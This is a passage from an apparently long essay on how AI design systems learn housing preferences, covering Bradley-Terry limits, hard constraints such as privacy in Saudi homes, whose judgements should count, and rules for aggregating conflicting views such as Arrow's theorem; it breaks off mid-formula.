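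The Bradley-Terry formula, used to learn from comparisons, always gives a probability strictly between 0 and 1, so it cannot exactly represent a household that never chooses X over Y. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that comparisons fit the formula only if every option has a strength greater than zero and people choose between any two options in the ratio of their strengths. For this household, X would need a strength of zero. Training can therefore keep reducing its penalty by widening the gap between the scores of X and Y. A gap of 4.6 points means a 99% chance of choosing Y, and a gap of 7 means about 99.9%. Where the gap stops growing depends largely on training settings that are unrelated to the household's beliefs.

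A comparison also doesn't record how much worse the losing option was. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024) illustrates this with a good route across a grid, a bad one, and a third that is slightly worse than the bad one. The comparisons rank the routes correctly, but they don't show that the good route is much better than the other two, which are nearly equal. Similarly, a household that slightly prefers Y and a household that could never live in X will both click on Y.

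Pooling the answers of many households makes this even harder. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons can't reveal which types of judge a population contains. Suppose people compare flats A, B and C, and every pair splits 50–50. Half the households could rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, so that nobody puts B last. But the votes would be the same if half ranked them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, and then half the households would put B last. Asking each household to rank all three flats would distinguish these cases.

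### Filters, limits and questions

The simplest solution is to ask people which conditions are binding, discard every plan that fails one, and rank the rest. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, defend this kind of ordering for AI systems in general. They argue that better performance on softer goals should not compensate for breaking a constraint, and that a system has to work out which constraints apply in each situation. In their framework, the system can also ask for clarification or refer a decision to a person.

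In the example, the filter removes X and the system recommends Y. If every available flat has privacy below 4, the system should report that none qualifies. The household can then keep looking or decide for itself what to give up.

A filter can only choose among the plans the generator draws. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that a model trained hard on one set of weights concentrates on outputs that score best on those weights. If a user's weights favour a different output, the model serves that user worse than a system that selects outputs afterwards by the user's criteria. A generator trained hard on the 3-to-2 formula would mostly draw flats like X, so few of its plans would pass the filter.

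Developers can also build the requirement into training. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training a chatbot with a reward that is zero for a truly unsafe answer, however helpful it is. A floor-plan generator could likewise get zero reward for any flat with a privacy score below 4.

Another chatbot method, Safe RLHF, collects separate judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness, then maximises helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit. An average is a poor safeguard for homes, because a generator could meet the limit with 95 well-screened flats and five completely exposed ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) strengthens the method by requiring high confidence that the trained model stays within its limit. But that assurance covers the model as a whole, so a family still has no assurance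 that its own flat will be screened.

Software can check some requirements directly, without learning them from comparisons. To test whether a home lets a family receive guests separately, it can treat the plan as a network of rooms, close off the ones a guest would use, and check whether the family can still get from the bedrooms to the kitchen and bathroom. A flat fails if the only way to the kitchen runs through the room where guests sit, though adding one door may fix it. The reward described earlier, which favours the most accessible living room, could push a generator towards plans that fail this test.

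### Seventeen women and their doors

A developer who has learned all this could make the opposite mistake by adding a "Muslim household" setting that closes off the living room and shrinks the windows. In *Privacy, modesty, hospitality, and the design of Muslim homes*, Othman, Aird and Buys (2015) reviewed 19 publications and found that Muslims in different countries share guidelines on those three principles but build and use their homes differently, because each country's culture also matters.

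Views vary within a single region too. AlKhateeb (2015), in *An Investigation into the Concept of Privacy in Contemporary Saudi Houses*, interviewed five women over forty and twelve younger women in eastern Saudi Arabia. Most wanted rooms they could close, and several insisted on separating male and female visitors. But one said that "without a door, there is no privacy", while another thought bedrooms needed walls but a living room did not. A third wanted as few doors as possible, yet rejected a fully open plan because she belonged to "a private society".

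One woman rated the importance of privacy at 6 for herself and 10 for her husband. A system that averaged the two would record an 8, which describes neither of them. The same woman said that male and female visitors must be completely separated, by sight and by sound. Her moderate rating gives no hint of this strict requirement, so a questionnaire that asked only for ratings would have missed it. (The husband's 10 is her estimate, as AlKhateeb interviewed only women.)

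Another participant objected to being "trapped in a room" whenever a male visitor came. She and a neighbour who cares mainly about keeping men and women apart might both want the same second route to the kitchen.

Some requirements come from people who don't live in the home. One woman said her in-laws were more conservative than she was, which affected how she hosted them. In a pilot interview, another woman wanted visual separation in case her son married someone from a more conservative family.

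People also protect privacy through their behaviour. AlKhateeb spent ten weeks observing the home of two retired sisters, where male relatives called out before entering a room. *The Dynamic Nature of Privacy in Jeddah Homes* (2024), a doctoral thesis, also finds that approaches to gender segregation vary with the occasion, the relationship and the household. A family that needs separation only when certain guests come might prefer a sliding partition to a permanent wall.

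These studies are small, and AlKhateeb found her participants through social connections. The studies show that devout households in one country disagree, but not how common each view is.

### Who speaks for the tradition

Landlords, husbands and architects make decisions on behalf of religion, and the people who live with the result may disagree. For *Domestic Window Design and Interior Daylight in Jeddah*, Shatwan (2018) interviewed 23 women, most of them living in flats, and 17 were dissatisfied with the daylight. The minimum gap between buildings was two metres at the sides and back, so neighbours could see in unless the women covered their windows. Conservative landlords fitted tinted glass to protect privacy. None of the women was satisfied with it, but they had no right to change it. The husbands of six women had also chosen the flat without giving them a say.

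Of the 23 women, 21 didn't want a roshan, the traditional latticed wooden window of old Jeddah, in their homes, although 11 called it beautiful. Architects have praised the roshan for letting in light and air while preventing strangers from seeing in, but the women complained about weak light, dust and cleaning, and two said that passers-by could see in anyway. A system that treated the roshan as the authentic Islamic window would have given almost all of these women something they rejected.

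Even the closed-off house is partly a modern idea. Fawaz Abdul Salam's review of Stefan Maneval's *New Islamic Urbanism* (2019) summarises how Jeddah came to build high walls and screened windows. In the early twentieth century, men did business and lodged pilgrims on the ground floors of houses, while women held their own social gatherings upstairs. In the 1980s, planners, academics and architects criticised the Western-influenced building of the previous two decades and called for a return to Islamic principles of privacy. Houses built since then emphasise privacy more, and people who don't lead conservative lives have also taken to them. Some use their high walls to host events that the authorities would not allow in public.

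An AI trained on Jeddah houses from these decades would therefore learn one generation's interpretation of Islam and the habits of people who wanted walls for other reasons.

The designer of a home needs to know which religious requirements its residents consider binding, and the residents can say. The designer doesn't have to settle what Islam requires. Scholars are better placed to answer that, and they disagree among themselves. When nobody knows who will live in a building, the safest course is to make the common requirements easy to meet, for example with a room that can be closed off, and let residents decide whether to use it.

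### Private homes and shared ones

The argument for treating a religious requirement as a constraint in a private home has three premises:

1. People who consider a requirement binding can't use a home that breaks it in the ordinary way. They may have to cover themselves indoors, stop inviting guests, or act against their conscience.
2. The people who want the requirement also bear its costs, such as a darker room or a higher rent.
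3. Others need a strong reason to override people's choices about their own homes when those people bear the costs.

The argument doesn't depend on the religion being true, so atheists can accept it. It also gives religion no special status. A wheelchair user's need for a step-free entrance has the same structure, because a better view doesn't compensate for steps.

People may label every wish a requirement to get their way. Those paying for their own home have a good reason not to, because each requirement narrows their choice. If each of four independent requirements rules out half the available flats, only one flat in sixteen is left. The worry is more serious in subsidised housing, where someone else may pay for a feature such as an extra door.

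The second premise often fails inside a household. When a landlord tints a window, the woman who spends her day behind it loses daylight. A reasonable rule is that only the person who would be seen can insist on a requirement about being seen, or waive it. A husband may believe that his faith gives him a duty to protect his family's privacy. That duty may guide his own conduct, but it doesn't show that his wife should live without daylight. Many of the women AlKhateeb interviewed wanted privacy for themselves, so it would also be wrong to assume that women want it only because men demand it.

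A design system should ask each adult separately, because whoever pays the rent may not know, or may not report, what the others want. It should also favour features that residents can adjust, such as a blind that a woman can raise when she likes, over permanent ones, such as a film on the glass.

Adjustable features have limits. The women in Jeddah weren't satisfied with curtains because they still had to choose between light and privacy. The three who lived on top floors, with large windows and more space between buildings, were happy with their daylight. More distance between the buildings was the better solution, but a system that only scores finished flats would never suggest it.

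Religious requirements affect other people more in shared spaces. Running one of a building's two lifts in Sabbath mode is a small inconvenience, but if the building has only one lift, every resident who uses it has a slower journey each Saturday, including anyone who needs to get to hospital. Separate entrances for men and women would impose more on neighbours, because even those who don't share the belief would have to follow the rule.

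A rule that honours requirements about what believers themselves do, but rejects any that restrict other people, would be hard to apply because many requirements do both. For example, a family that refuses to be overlooked is also asking its neighbours not to put windows in certain places. The traditional Saudi rule covered claims on both sides, since it protected neighbours from being overlooked and from losing their light.

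Suppose one family requires that nobody can see into its courtyard, and the family next door needs daylight in a room whose only outside wall faces that courtyard. A narrow window near the ceiling, like those in traditional Saudi houses, might satisfy both. If it doesn't let in enough light, no design meets both constraints, so the filter returns nothing. Someone then has to decide which family gives way, even though both can call their claim non-negotiable.

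## Whose judgement should count

Developers also choose between rival claims when they decide whose judgements a design system should learn from.

Suppose a housing company wants to replace a block of 80 rented flats from the 1960s, and a design system has to learn what a good replacement would look like. The company could ask the tenants, the neighbours, its own managers, architects, or the people a bad design would hurt most. It could also try to take account of the people who will live there in 2080, though it can't ask them.

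Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that developers need principles that people with very different moral beliefs could accept as fair, and don't have to find the true moral theory first. One way to find such principles is the veil of ignorance, John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing what position in society they will occupy. Someone who might turn out to be the landlord, a tenant or a tenant's disabled visitor would probably not let any one of them decide everything. It would be safer to give each a say over the parts of the building that affect them most, and the arguments for the various claimants mostly support that too.

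### The people who live there

The case for residents is the most familiar:

1. Residents spend more time in a building than anyone else, so they suffer most from its faults.
2. They know things about it that outsiders don't, such as which staircase people avoid at night.
3. People who know a lot about a decision and have a lot at stake in it should have the most influence over it.

People often learn to want only what they can get. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, who had no reliable clean water. They seemed to feel no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to expect better. Tenants who have cooked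 in a dark kitchen for thirty years may likewise call it fine, and a design system that takes their answer at face value will give them another dark kitchen.

But this objection also lets a planner dismiss any answer she dislikes, so critics call it paternalistic. In the 1950s, Boston's authorities declared the West End a slum and demolished it. The sociologist Herbert Gans had lived there just before the demolition, and in *The Urban Villagers* (1962) he described a cheap but functioning neighbourhood that many residents were attached to.

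Wanting less can also be sensible. Elster distinguishes unconscious adaptation from a deliberate change of desires, as when someone gives up a garden and learns to enjoy a balcony. And people don't always adapt. Most of the women Shatwan interviewed in Jeddah lived with poor daylight and were still dissatisfied with it.

A fair test would let the residents decide. The company could have some tenants spend a week in a flat with a bright kitchen, tell them how much that kitchen would add to the rent, and ask again which kitchen they prefer. If they change their minds, their first answer was a poor guide, but if they still prefer the old kitchen, the company has no good reason to overrule them. This test is expensive, so it makes sense to reserve it for things like daylight and damp, where there is independent reason to think people may have got used to something bad for them.

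### Neighbours, passers-by and strangers on the internet

The tenants' judgement leaves out the school next door, which may lose its afternoon sun. Robert Goodin takes up this kind of exclusion in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). A group can't settle by vote who belongs to the group, he points out, because someone must first decide who may take part in that vote. The most promising answer is the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. Applied to a building, the argument runs:

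1. People deserve a say in decisions that affect their interests.
2. A building affects people who never enter it, for example through its shadow and its noise.
3. So those people deserve a say in its design.

Goodin argues that the principle has to cover everyone whom any possible decision might affect. If the tenants decide, they may choose a low block that shades nobody, while the company may choose a tower that shades the school. Whether the decision affects the school therefore depends on who makes it, so nobody can tell beforehand whether the school's interests should count. Applied this way, the principle would in practice give almost everyone a vote on almost everything. If that is impossible, Goodin suggests limiting what a group may do to outsiders, or requiring it to compensate them.

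*Democracy and Proportionality* (Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey, 2010) offers a better version of the principle, in which people's influence is proportional to their stake. A person who walks past once a year would then have less influence than a tenant who can't sleep. The neighbours would have a lot of say over the height of the block and what happens at street level, and hardly any over the kitchens. A developer could apply this by asking neighbours to compare only the outsides of buildings.

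A harder problem is that neighbours may be upset about who is moving in. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin used the term "external preferences" for preferences about what other people should have, and argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that counting them can deny people equal treatment. For the same reason, a neighbour's vote against large flats shouldn't count if she casts it because she doesn't want large families nearby. But a click on a picture of a block with smaller flats looks the same whether she's worried about losing light or about the families. Developers would also have to ask for reasons, and people with bad reasons may well give better-sounding ones.

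Place Pulse has the opposite problem, because it collected votes from people who would never walk down the streets they were judging. That may be good enough for research on perception. But if a city uses the scores to decide which streets to improve, then under the all-affected principle the residents, whom nobody asked, have a strong claim to a say and those voters have none.

### The company that pays

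Owners and clients can argue as follows:

1. The client pays for the building and loses money if it fails.
2. People may generally do what they like with their own property, within the law.
3. If someone commissions a design system for their own property, it should pursue their goals.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, borrows a framework from economics in which a principal delegates a task to an agent, as a shareholder does to a manager. With an AI system, the principal might be the company that deploys it or a person it affects. Even a transparent system that performs almost perfectly can serve one of these principals at the other's expense. For example, a system that finds the layout with the highest rent per square metre might do exactly what the company wants and still harm the tenants. So it makes little sense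 to call a system aligned (acting on the right people's values) without saying for whom.

The company might answer that it has to please tenants or its flats will stand empty. That holds if tenants have other options. In a city with a long waiting list for housing, even dark flats fill up, and the neighbours aren't customers.

A better reply from the client is that if everyone else can add requirements without paying for them, the block may become too expensive to build, and then 80 households have no home there. This supports the client's authority over the budget, but not over how to spend every part of it. It also shows a weakness in the usual training data, where people compare two pictures without prices and naturally choose the bigger balcony. A developer who wants to know whether tenants would give up something else for that balcony should put the rent next to each picture.

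### Architects judging for other people

Trained designers have a different sort of claim, since many of them will never see the finished block:

1. Designers can spot faults in a drawing that most people would miss, such as a bedroom with no room for a bed.
2. They have seen how similar designs turned out.
3. Developers should use the most accurate judges available.

Yin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a generator on roughly this basis in *FloorPlan-LLaMa*. They trained 32 experts in architectural design to score floor plans and disqualified those who scored too inconsistently. Of the 29 who remained, 25 scored the plans and four checked the scores. The plans included 14,000 homes from RPLAN, the collection of Chinese flats, and 10,000 drawn by generators. Each plan was scored from 1 to 10 for functionality, flow (how people move through the home) and overall quality, and the final scores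 were averages from five experts. The checkers reviewed 30% of the scores, and experts rescored plans with large discrepancies.

Each of these steps makes the data more consistent. They remove carelessness, but they may also remove real disagreement between competent architects about how people should live.

The researchers sorted the plans into 165 categories by number of rooms, and 63% of the categories scored below 5. They conclude that RPLAN contains many unreasonable homes, and that the output of generators not trained on architects' judgements does too. They may be right, but nobody asked the people who presumably live in many of the RPLAN homes what they think of them.

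After fine-tuning on a preference model trained with these marks, the generator's average score rose from 6.27 to 7.18 for functionality, and from 6.31 to 6.62 overall. These gains are weak evidence, because the preference model that guided the training also gave the scores. A better test used 13 new judges, eight of them doctoral students in architecture and five professional architects. They gave the fine-tuned generator the highest average of the systems compared. Their marks for it varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points on the ten-point scale, though their marks for the other generators varied more.

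So the generator does learn what architects like, but residents may not like the same things. Three architects with doctorates also wrote comments on sample plans, and they repeatedly marked down homes in which a bathroom or bedroom couldn't be reached directly from the living room. By that standard, they might also mark down many Swiss flats, which have corridors, and homes designed so that the family can move about unseen while guests sit in the living room. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that preferences depend on context and that their generator may reproduce biases in its training data. They suggest involving a wider range of experts as a remedy.

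Architects are also poor at guessing what other people will like, at least in the look of large buildings. In *Architects Predict Lay Evaluations of Large Contemporary Buildings* (2001), Brown and Gifford asked practising architects to predict how laypeople would rate such buildings. The architects correctly expected the public to be more favourable than they were, but their predictions for particular buildings correlated poorly with the actual ratings. Some architects predicted better than others, so a developer could in principle test them and pick the best.

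The gap seems to come partly from how architects and laypeople interpret a building. Gifford, Hine and colleagues (2002), in *Why architects and laypersons judge buildings differently*, scored 59 physical features of 42 large contemporary buildings and had both groups rate the buildings for beauty and six other qualities, including friendliness and complexity. The two groups formed different impressions from the same features, and so judged the buildings' beauty differently.

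Agreement among architects doesn't show that they are right, because it may come from their shared education. *Entropy as a Lens*, an eye-tracking study, found that architects' gaze patterns resembled one another more than laypeople's did, and links this to training. The choice of question also matters. *Shape familiarity modulates preference for curvature in drawings of common-use objects* describes an experiment in which architects and designers rated curved rooms as more beautiful but were no more likely to enter them, while non-experts were more likely to enter curved rooms but didn't rate them as more beautiful. A developer could therefore conclude that either group is the one that prefers curves, depending on which question was asked.

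Most of this evidence concerns appearance. The gap may well be smaller for layout, because everyone wants a bedroom that fits a bed. It makes sense to let residents say what they want and let architects judge whether a plan provides it. FLOORA's instructions blur these roles. When in doubt, its architects were to choose the layout they would rather receive if they had to produce a working plan that day, which substitutes their own preferences for those of residents.

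### Christopher Alexander's arcade

All of this assumes that people want different things from buildings. Christopher Alexander, an architect trained in mathematics who taught at Berkeley, thought that they mostly want the same thing and have lost touch with it. Nikos Salingaros, a mathematician who builds on Alexander's work, gives the idea a biological basis. The argument is:

1. All humans share a nervous system that evolved in natural surroundings.
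2. It responds well to certain geometrical qualities that are common in nature.
3. So buildings with those qualities are better for people everywhere, and a local opinion to the contrary is a product of fashion or training.

In *How Architecture Builds Intelligence*, Salingaros (2024) describes "living geometry" as a set of qualities that includes detail at every scale, symmetries within larger symmetries, and overall harmony. If Salingaros is right that these qualities matter for health, a design system could learn more from sensors than from surveys. *Living geometry, AI tools, and Alexander's 15 fundamental properties* (Salingaros, 2025) proposes using AI both to confirm the health effect and to evaluate designs before and after construction.

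The best evidence Salingaros cites concerns fractals, patterns that look similar at different magnifications. A fractal's dimension measures how densely it fills the page, from 1 for a smooth line to 2 for a solid area. One group of researchers recorded brain activity and found that fractals with dimensions between 1.3 and 1.5 reduced stress. Salingaros also cites eye-tracking studies in which blank façades did not attract unconscious attention. He admits that nobody has yet systematically studied how geometry affects the brain.

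Some architectural preferences are shared across cultures. Dai, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Aesthetic judgment of architecture for Chinese observers*, found that Chinese observers like high ceilings and open spaces, as Western observers do. But the Chinese observers preferred curved rooms only when the ceiling was low and the space closed, whereas earlier studies had found a general Western preference for curves.

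Even if the biology is right, it leaves most of the design undecided. Salingaros finds living geometry in traditional architecture all over the world, which includes houses with different arrangements for guests, cooking and sleep. So the housing company can't use the theory to choose among those arrangements. The roshan, Jeddah's latticed window, has the kind of fine, repeated detail he recommends, yet hardly any of the women Shatwan interviewed wanted one at home.

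Alexander offered another kind of evidence in his November 1982 debate with the architect Peter Eisenman at Harvard, published as Alexander and Eisenman (1983), *Contrasting Concepts of Harmony in Architecture*. He said that to design an arcade, he would build a full-size mock-up from scrap timber and adjust the columns, spacing and ceiling until it felt comfortable. He said that when a group did this together, their opinions tended to converge, but that they wouldn't agree if they used sketches.

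Alexander gave no figures, and people who spend a day moving timber together may converge because they talk to each other. Researchers could test this easily enough by having separate groups from different countries build the arcade on the same site and comparing the results. If he was right about sketches, though, nearly every system in this field has a problem, because it learns from people looking at pictures and drawings.

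Eisenman replied that he didn't want comfort. He admired an arcade by Rafael Moneo in Logroño, Spain, whose columns looked too thin, because it expressed how fragile people feel in a world of machines. Most Americans might be comfortable with Mantovani's light orchestral music, he said, but that didn't mean he had to live with it. Alexander asked whether there wasn't already enough anxiety without architects creating more. Eisenman answered that comfortable buildings might lull people into thinking that all was well. Decades later, in NYRA's *Oozing Feeling*, he still rejected Alexander's ideas of comfort and harmony.

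Eisenman himself is a counterexample to a universal response, unless his taste is a symptom of something, as Alexander thought. Alexander suggested that modern architects avoid simple forms such as the pitched roof because they are afraid of the feelings these evoke. This argument is risky, because no observation could count against it if agreement confirms it and disagreement only shows that someone is repressing their feelings. Eisenman's position also has a problem, because he can turn Mantovani off, while the people of Logroño have to walk through the arcade to reach their town hall.

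### Do different standards mean that none is better?

Someone who gives up on a universal standard may go to the other extreme and reason like this:

1. Different cultures have different standards for good homes.
2. So no culture's standard is better than any other's.

Disagreement between cultures about what makes a good home doesn't show that none of them is wrong. People once disagreed about whether dirty water spreads cholera, and some of them were wrong. Disagreement about homes might be different, but showing that would take a further argument, such as that only a culture's own opinion can make a home good or bad. That is hard to believe, because a house that fills with smoke whenever somebody cooks is bad for the people in it, whatever their culture thinks of it.

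Relativism also doesn't support tolerance, although people often like it because they think it does. If no standard is better than another, then "respect other cultures' ways of building" is no better than "replace them with ours". Bernard Williams made this point in *Morality* (1972).

Many apparent differences in values may also come from applying the same value under different conditions. Thick walls with small windows keep a house comfortable in a hot, dry climate, and large south-facing windows do the same in Norway. *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment* (Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez, 2025) cites research showing that people can act very differently on values with the same name, and connects this with the relativist idea that values depend on context. But if people act differently because their conditions differ, that is not evidence for relativism.

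One way to tell a difference in values from a difference in conditions is to ask what people would do if the conditions changed. Old Saudi houses had few ground-floor windows onto the street. If heat was the only reason, residents should be happy with larger windows once they have better glass and air conditioning, but not if the reason was privacy. The distinction matters to developers because a system can adapt to different conditions using local data on climate and prices, but it can't learn a different value without judgements from people who hold it.

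People who share a value can still disagree about a building. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) gives the example of a polluting factory. One person defends it because jobs are good for the community, and another opposes it because pollution is bad for the community. A questionnaire that asked only how much they cared about their community would not show this disagreement.

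European conservationists had long put great weight on preserving a monument's original material, which suits stone cathedrals better than Japanese timber buildings. The shrine at Ise, for example, is traditionally rebuilt every twenty years. In 1994, experts from 28 countries met in Nara, Japan, and agreed on the *Nara Document on Authenticity*. It rejects fixed criteria for authenticity and requires people to judge heritage within the culture it belongs to. It assigns responsibility for a site first to the community that created it, and then to the one that looks after it.

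The document bases its rule on the respect due to all cultures, which it expects from everyone, so the rule isn't relativist even though it can sound that way. The rule is about heritage, so a Japanese community is the best judge of whether a rebuilt shrine is still the same shrine, but not necessarily of whether a new staircase is safe in a fire. The document also recognises that judgements differ within a culture, so a developer who follows local culture still has to choose which locals to ask.

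The case for local judges is therefore stronger if it doesn't rest on relativism. Local judges know what a room or a doorway means to the people who use it, and they have to live with what gets built.

### People for whom a bad design is worst

A flight of steps is a slight nuisance to most tenants and keeps a few of them out altogether. This gives the people most easily harmed a special claim:

1. The same fault can harm some people far more than others.
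2. Those people are often few, and surveys and public meetings tend to miss them.
3. If every answer counts equally, many small conveniences can outweigh their exclusion.
4. A fair process would not allow that.

LaCroix describes a similar problem in predictive policing, where systems learn from biased arrest records. The communities that suffer most from the errors have the least opportunity to correct them.

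In *Advocacy and Pluralism in Planning* (1965), the planner and lawyer Paul Davidoff argued that planners can't be neutral, because every plan depends on someone's goals. He proposed that instead of a city relying on a single official plan, different groups, including poor ones, should have their own planners, who would draw up rival plans and argue for them as lawyers do for their clients. An AI developer could do something similar by training a separate preference model for each group and having a generator draw the plan each group would favour. People would then see what they disagree about before anyone averages their preferences.

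But an advocate may misrepresent the group. In Montréal, Mushkani and Koseki's map for people with mobility impairments relied on the scores of two women. A model trained on those scores would use the two women's judgements to represent thousands of others who never chose them. Davidoff wanted planners to answer to the groups they represent. For a design system, this would mean letting members of a group inspect and reject the model's predictions about them.

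The needs of vulnerable groups can also conflict. Wheelchair users need a step-free route from pavement to road, while many blind people rely on the kerb to find where the road begins. Giving priority to whoever has most to lose doesn't settle this, because both groups could be hurt. Designers can often meet both needs with a dropped kerb and textured paving, but only if they have heard from both groups.

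### The tenants of 2080

Most of the people who will ever live in the new block can't be consulted. If it stands for a hundred years and households stay for ten years on average, its 80 flats will house about 800 households, and today's tenants will be at most a tenth of them. The argument for the other 720 is simple:

1. The block will affect later occupants as much as it affects the first ones.
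2. People's interests don't matter less because they live later.
3. So the design should take their interests into account.

A puzzle from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) threatens this argument. Large decisions change who meets whom, and therefore who is born. Some of the people who live in a badly designed block in 2080 might never have existed if the company had built a better one, so it's hard to say that the bad design made them worse off. Parfit didn't think this excused bad decisions. The company can still compare how well people would live in each block, whoever they turn out to be.

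The bigger practical difficulty is that nobody knows what future residents will want. Anyone who claims to speak for them can pass off their own taste as theirs, because future residents can't object. Old buildings that several generations have happily lived in offer some guidance, though many survive because they were well built or in a good location, and people have forgotten the ones that didn't survive.

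The company doesn't need to predict tastes if it makes the building easy to change. The Dutch architect John Habraken argued in *Supports* (1961) that housing should consist of a lasting structure, which the community decides on, and an interior that each household arranges for itself. Later tenants could then choose an open or closed kitchen.

Flexibility costs money, and today's tenants may have to pay for options that only richer people will use later. That is a good reason to limit flexibility to features that are cheap to provide now and very expensive to add later, such as a level entrance or a shaft wide enough for a lift. Later occupants' interests should often outweigh the first occupants' convenience in decisions about these features, but should hardly count in the choice of wall colours or kitchen cupboards, which the next tenant can change.

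## How to combine judgements that conflict

A city that asks residents what a new square should look like will get conflicting answers. Unlike a chatbot or a private flat, a square can't be adapted to each user, so the city needs a rule for aggregating these judgements into a single design. Developers who train one preference model on everybody's answers have also chosen an aggregation rule, whether or not they thought about it.

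### Seventy people who love a plan and thirty who don't

Suppose 100 residents score two plans for the square from 0 to 10.

| | 70 residents | 30 residents | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 8 | 2 | 6.2 | 2 |
| Plan B | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |

Averaging selects A, whose mean score is (70 × 8 + 30 × 2) / 100 = 6.2. A majority vote also selects A, by 70 to 30. A rule that protects the worst-off group selects B, because nobody scores it below 6.

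The argument for averaging is that it gives everyone's gains and losses the same weight. If A is chosen over B, 70 people gain 2 points each, or 140 in all, and 30 people lose 4 points each, or 120 in all, so averaging favours A. The argument for protecting the worst-off is that the gains go to other people, so they don't make up for what the 30 lose.

The veil of ignorance doesn't settle the matter. Rawls thought that people behind it would make sure the worst position was tolerable. The economist John Harsanyi argued that they would choose the highest average, since each of them would have an equal chance of being anybody. Here the choice is between a certain 6 and a gamble with a 70% chance of an 8 and a 30% chance of a 2, and reasonable people disagree about which is better. Rawls also meant his principle for a society's basic institutions, not for the design of its public squares.

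Both rules give odd results in extreme cases. If A scored 9 for the 70 people and 0 for the other 30, its average would rise to 6.3, so averaging would favour it even more. If A instead scored 10 for 99 people and 5 for one person, protecting the worst-off would still favour B, and 99 people would each give up 4 points so that one person could gain 1.

A compromise is to shrink high scores before averaging, so that an extra point counts for more when it goes to someone with a low score. With square roots, A averages 0.7 × √8 + 0.3 × √2, or about 2.40, and B averages √6, or about 2.45, so B wins. Plan A would need 74 supporters out of 100 to win, compared with 67 under plain averaging. No survey can show that square roots are the right amount of shrinking, because that depends on how much priority the worse-off deserve, which someone has to decide.

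These rules also assume that one person's points mean the same as another's. In this example, if a point means just 17% more to the 30 than to the 70, the loss outweighs the gain and averaging favours B.

Most design systems can't apply any of these rules, because pairwise comparisons don't record how strongly people prefer the winner. If the 70 people who preferred Plan A had scored it 6.1, barely above B, it would still win by 70 to 30, but its average would be about 4.9. A developer who wants to average scores or protect the worst-off has to ask how much people like each plan, and preferably why. If someone gives a plan a 2 because they can't get up the steps, rather than because the paving is dull, the score points to a requirement that the developer should check before averaging.

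It also matters whether the same people keep losing. A city that chooses designs for ten public squares by majority vote could disappoint the same 30% of voters every time. It could instead choose the designs they prefer for three of the ten, which is about as close to personalisation as shared space allows.

### Lawn, market or garden

With three options, majority voting may not produce a winner at all. Suppose three equally large groups rank the possible uses of the square like this:

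| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | Lawn | Market | Garden |
| Traders | Market | Garden | Lawn |
| Older residents | Garden | Lawn | Market |

Parents and older residents prefer the lawn to the market. Parents and traders prefer the market to the garden. Traders and older residents prefer the garden to the lawn. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, and whatever the city builds, two thirds of the residents would have preferred the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this problem in 1785. If the city holds a vote between two options and then a vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order decides the result.

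A preference model would hide the circle because it has to give each option a single score. Each option wins one contest and loses another by the same margin, so the best-fitting scores are equal. The model then predicts that residents split evenly on every pair, when they actually split two to one on each.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble isn't limited to majority voting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out, he considered every possible rule for turning people's rankings into a collective ranking. The theorem now usually has five conditions:

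- The rule works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always produces a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- There is no single person whose preferences the collective ranking always follows.
- The collective order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow's theorem states that with more than two options, no rule based on rankings meets all five. This doesn't make every decision arbitrary, but a developer should know which of the five a rule gives up.

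A preference model can violate the last condition. Suppose 60 residents rank the lawn first, then the market, then the garden, and 40 rank the market first, then the garden, then the lawn. The lawn beats each of the others by 60 to 40. But if everyone compares every pair once, the Bradley-Terry formula ranks the options by how many comparisons they win. The lawn wins 120. The market wins 140, because 40 people prefer it to the lawn and all 100 prefer it to the garden. So the model puts the market first. If the developer removes the garden, which was nobody's first choice, the model puts the lawn first.

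This may be reasonable, because the comparisons with the garden show that the lawn is the last choice of 40 people and the market is nobody's last choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar argument by Gerry Mackie that Arrow's condition excludes information about options that are relevant in the ordinary sense. But it also gives whoever chooses the pictures influence over the outcome. A developer could raise the market's score just by adding more gardens to the survey.

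Scores can avoid the problem because the theorem applies only to rankings. Arrow left out the strength of preferences because he thought it "seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another. If residents use a scale in roughly the same way, the city can average their scores or compare the lowest ones, and the resulting order of plans can't be circular. But the example of plans A and B showed how easily that assumption can fail.

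### Learning several sets of values at once

A developer could also learn the several rankings that a population holds instead of looking for one. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* and tested it on train journeys, not buildings.

The researchers first name the values at stake, which for train journeys were saving time, saving money and comfort. The method learns how well each option serves each value, and assumes that everyone agrees about this. People may still disagree about how much each value matters, so each group has its own weights:

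score = w1 × time + w2 × cost + w3 × comfort

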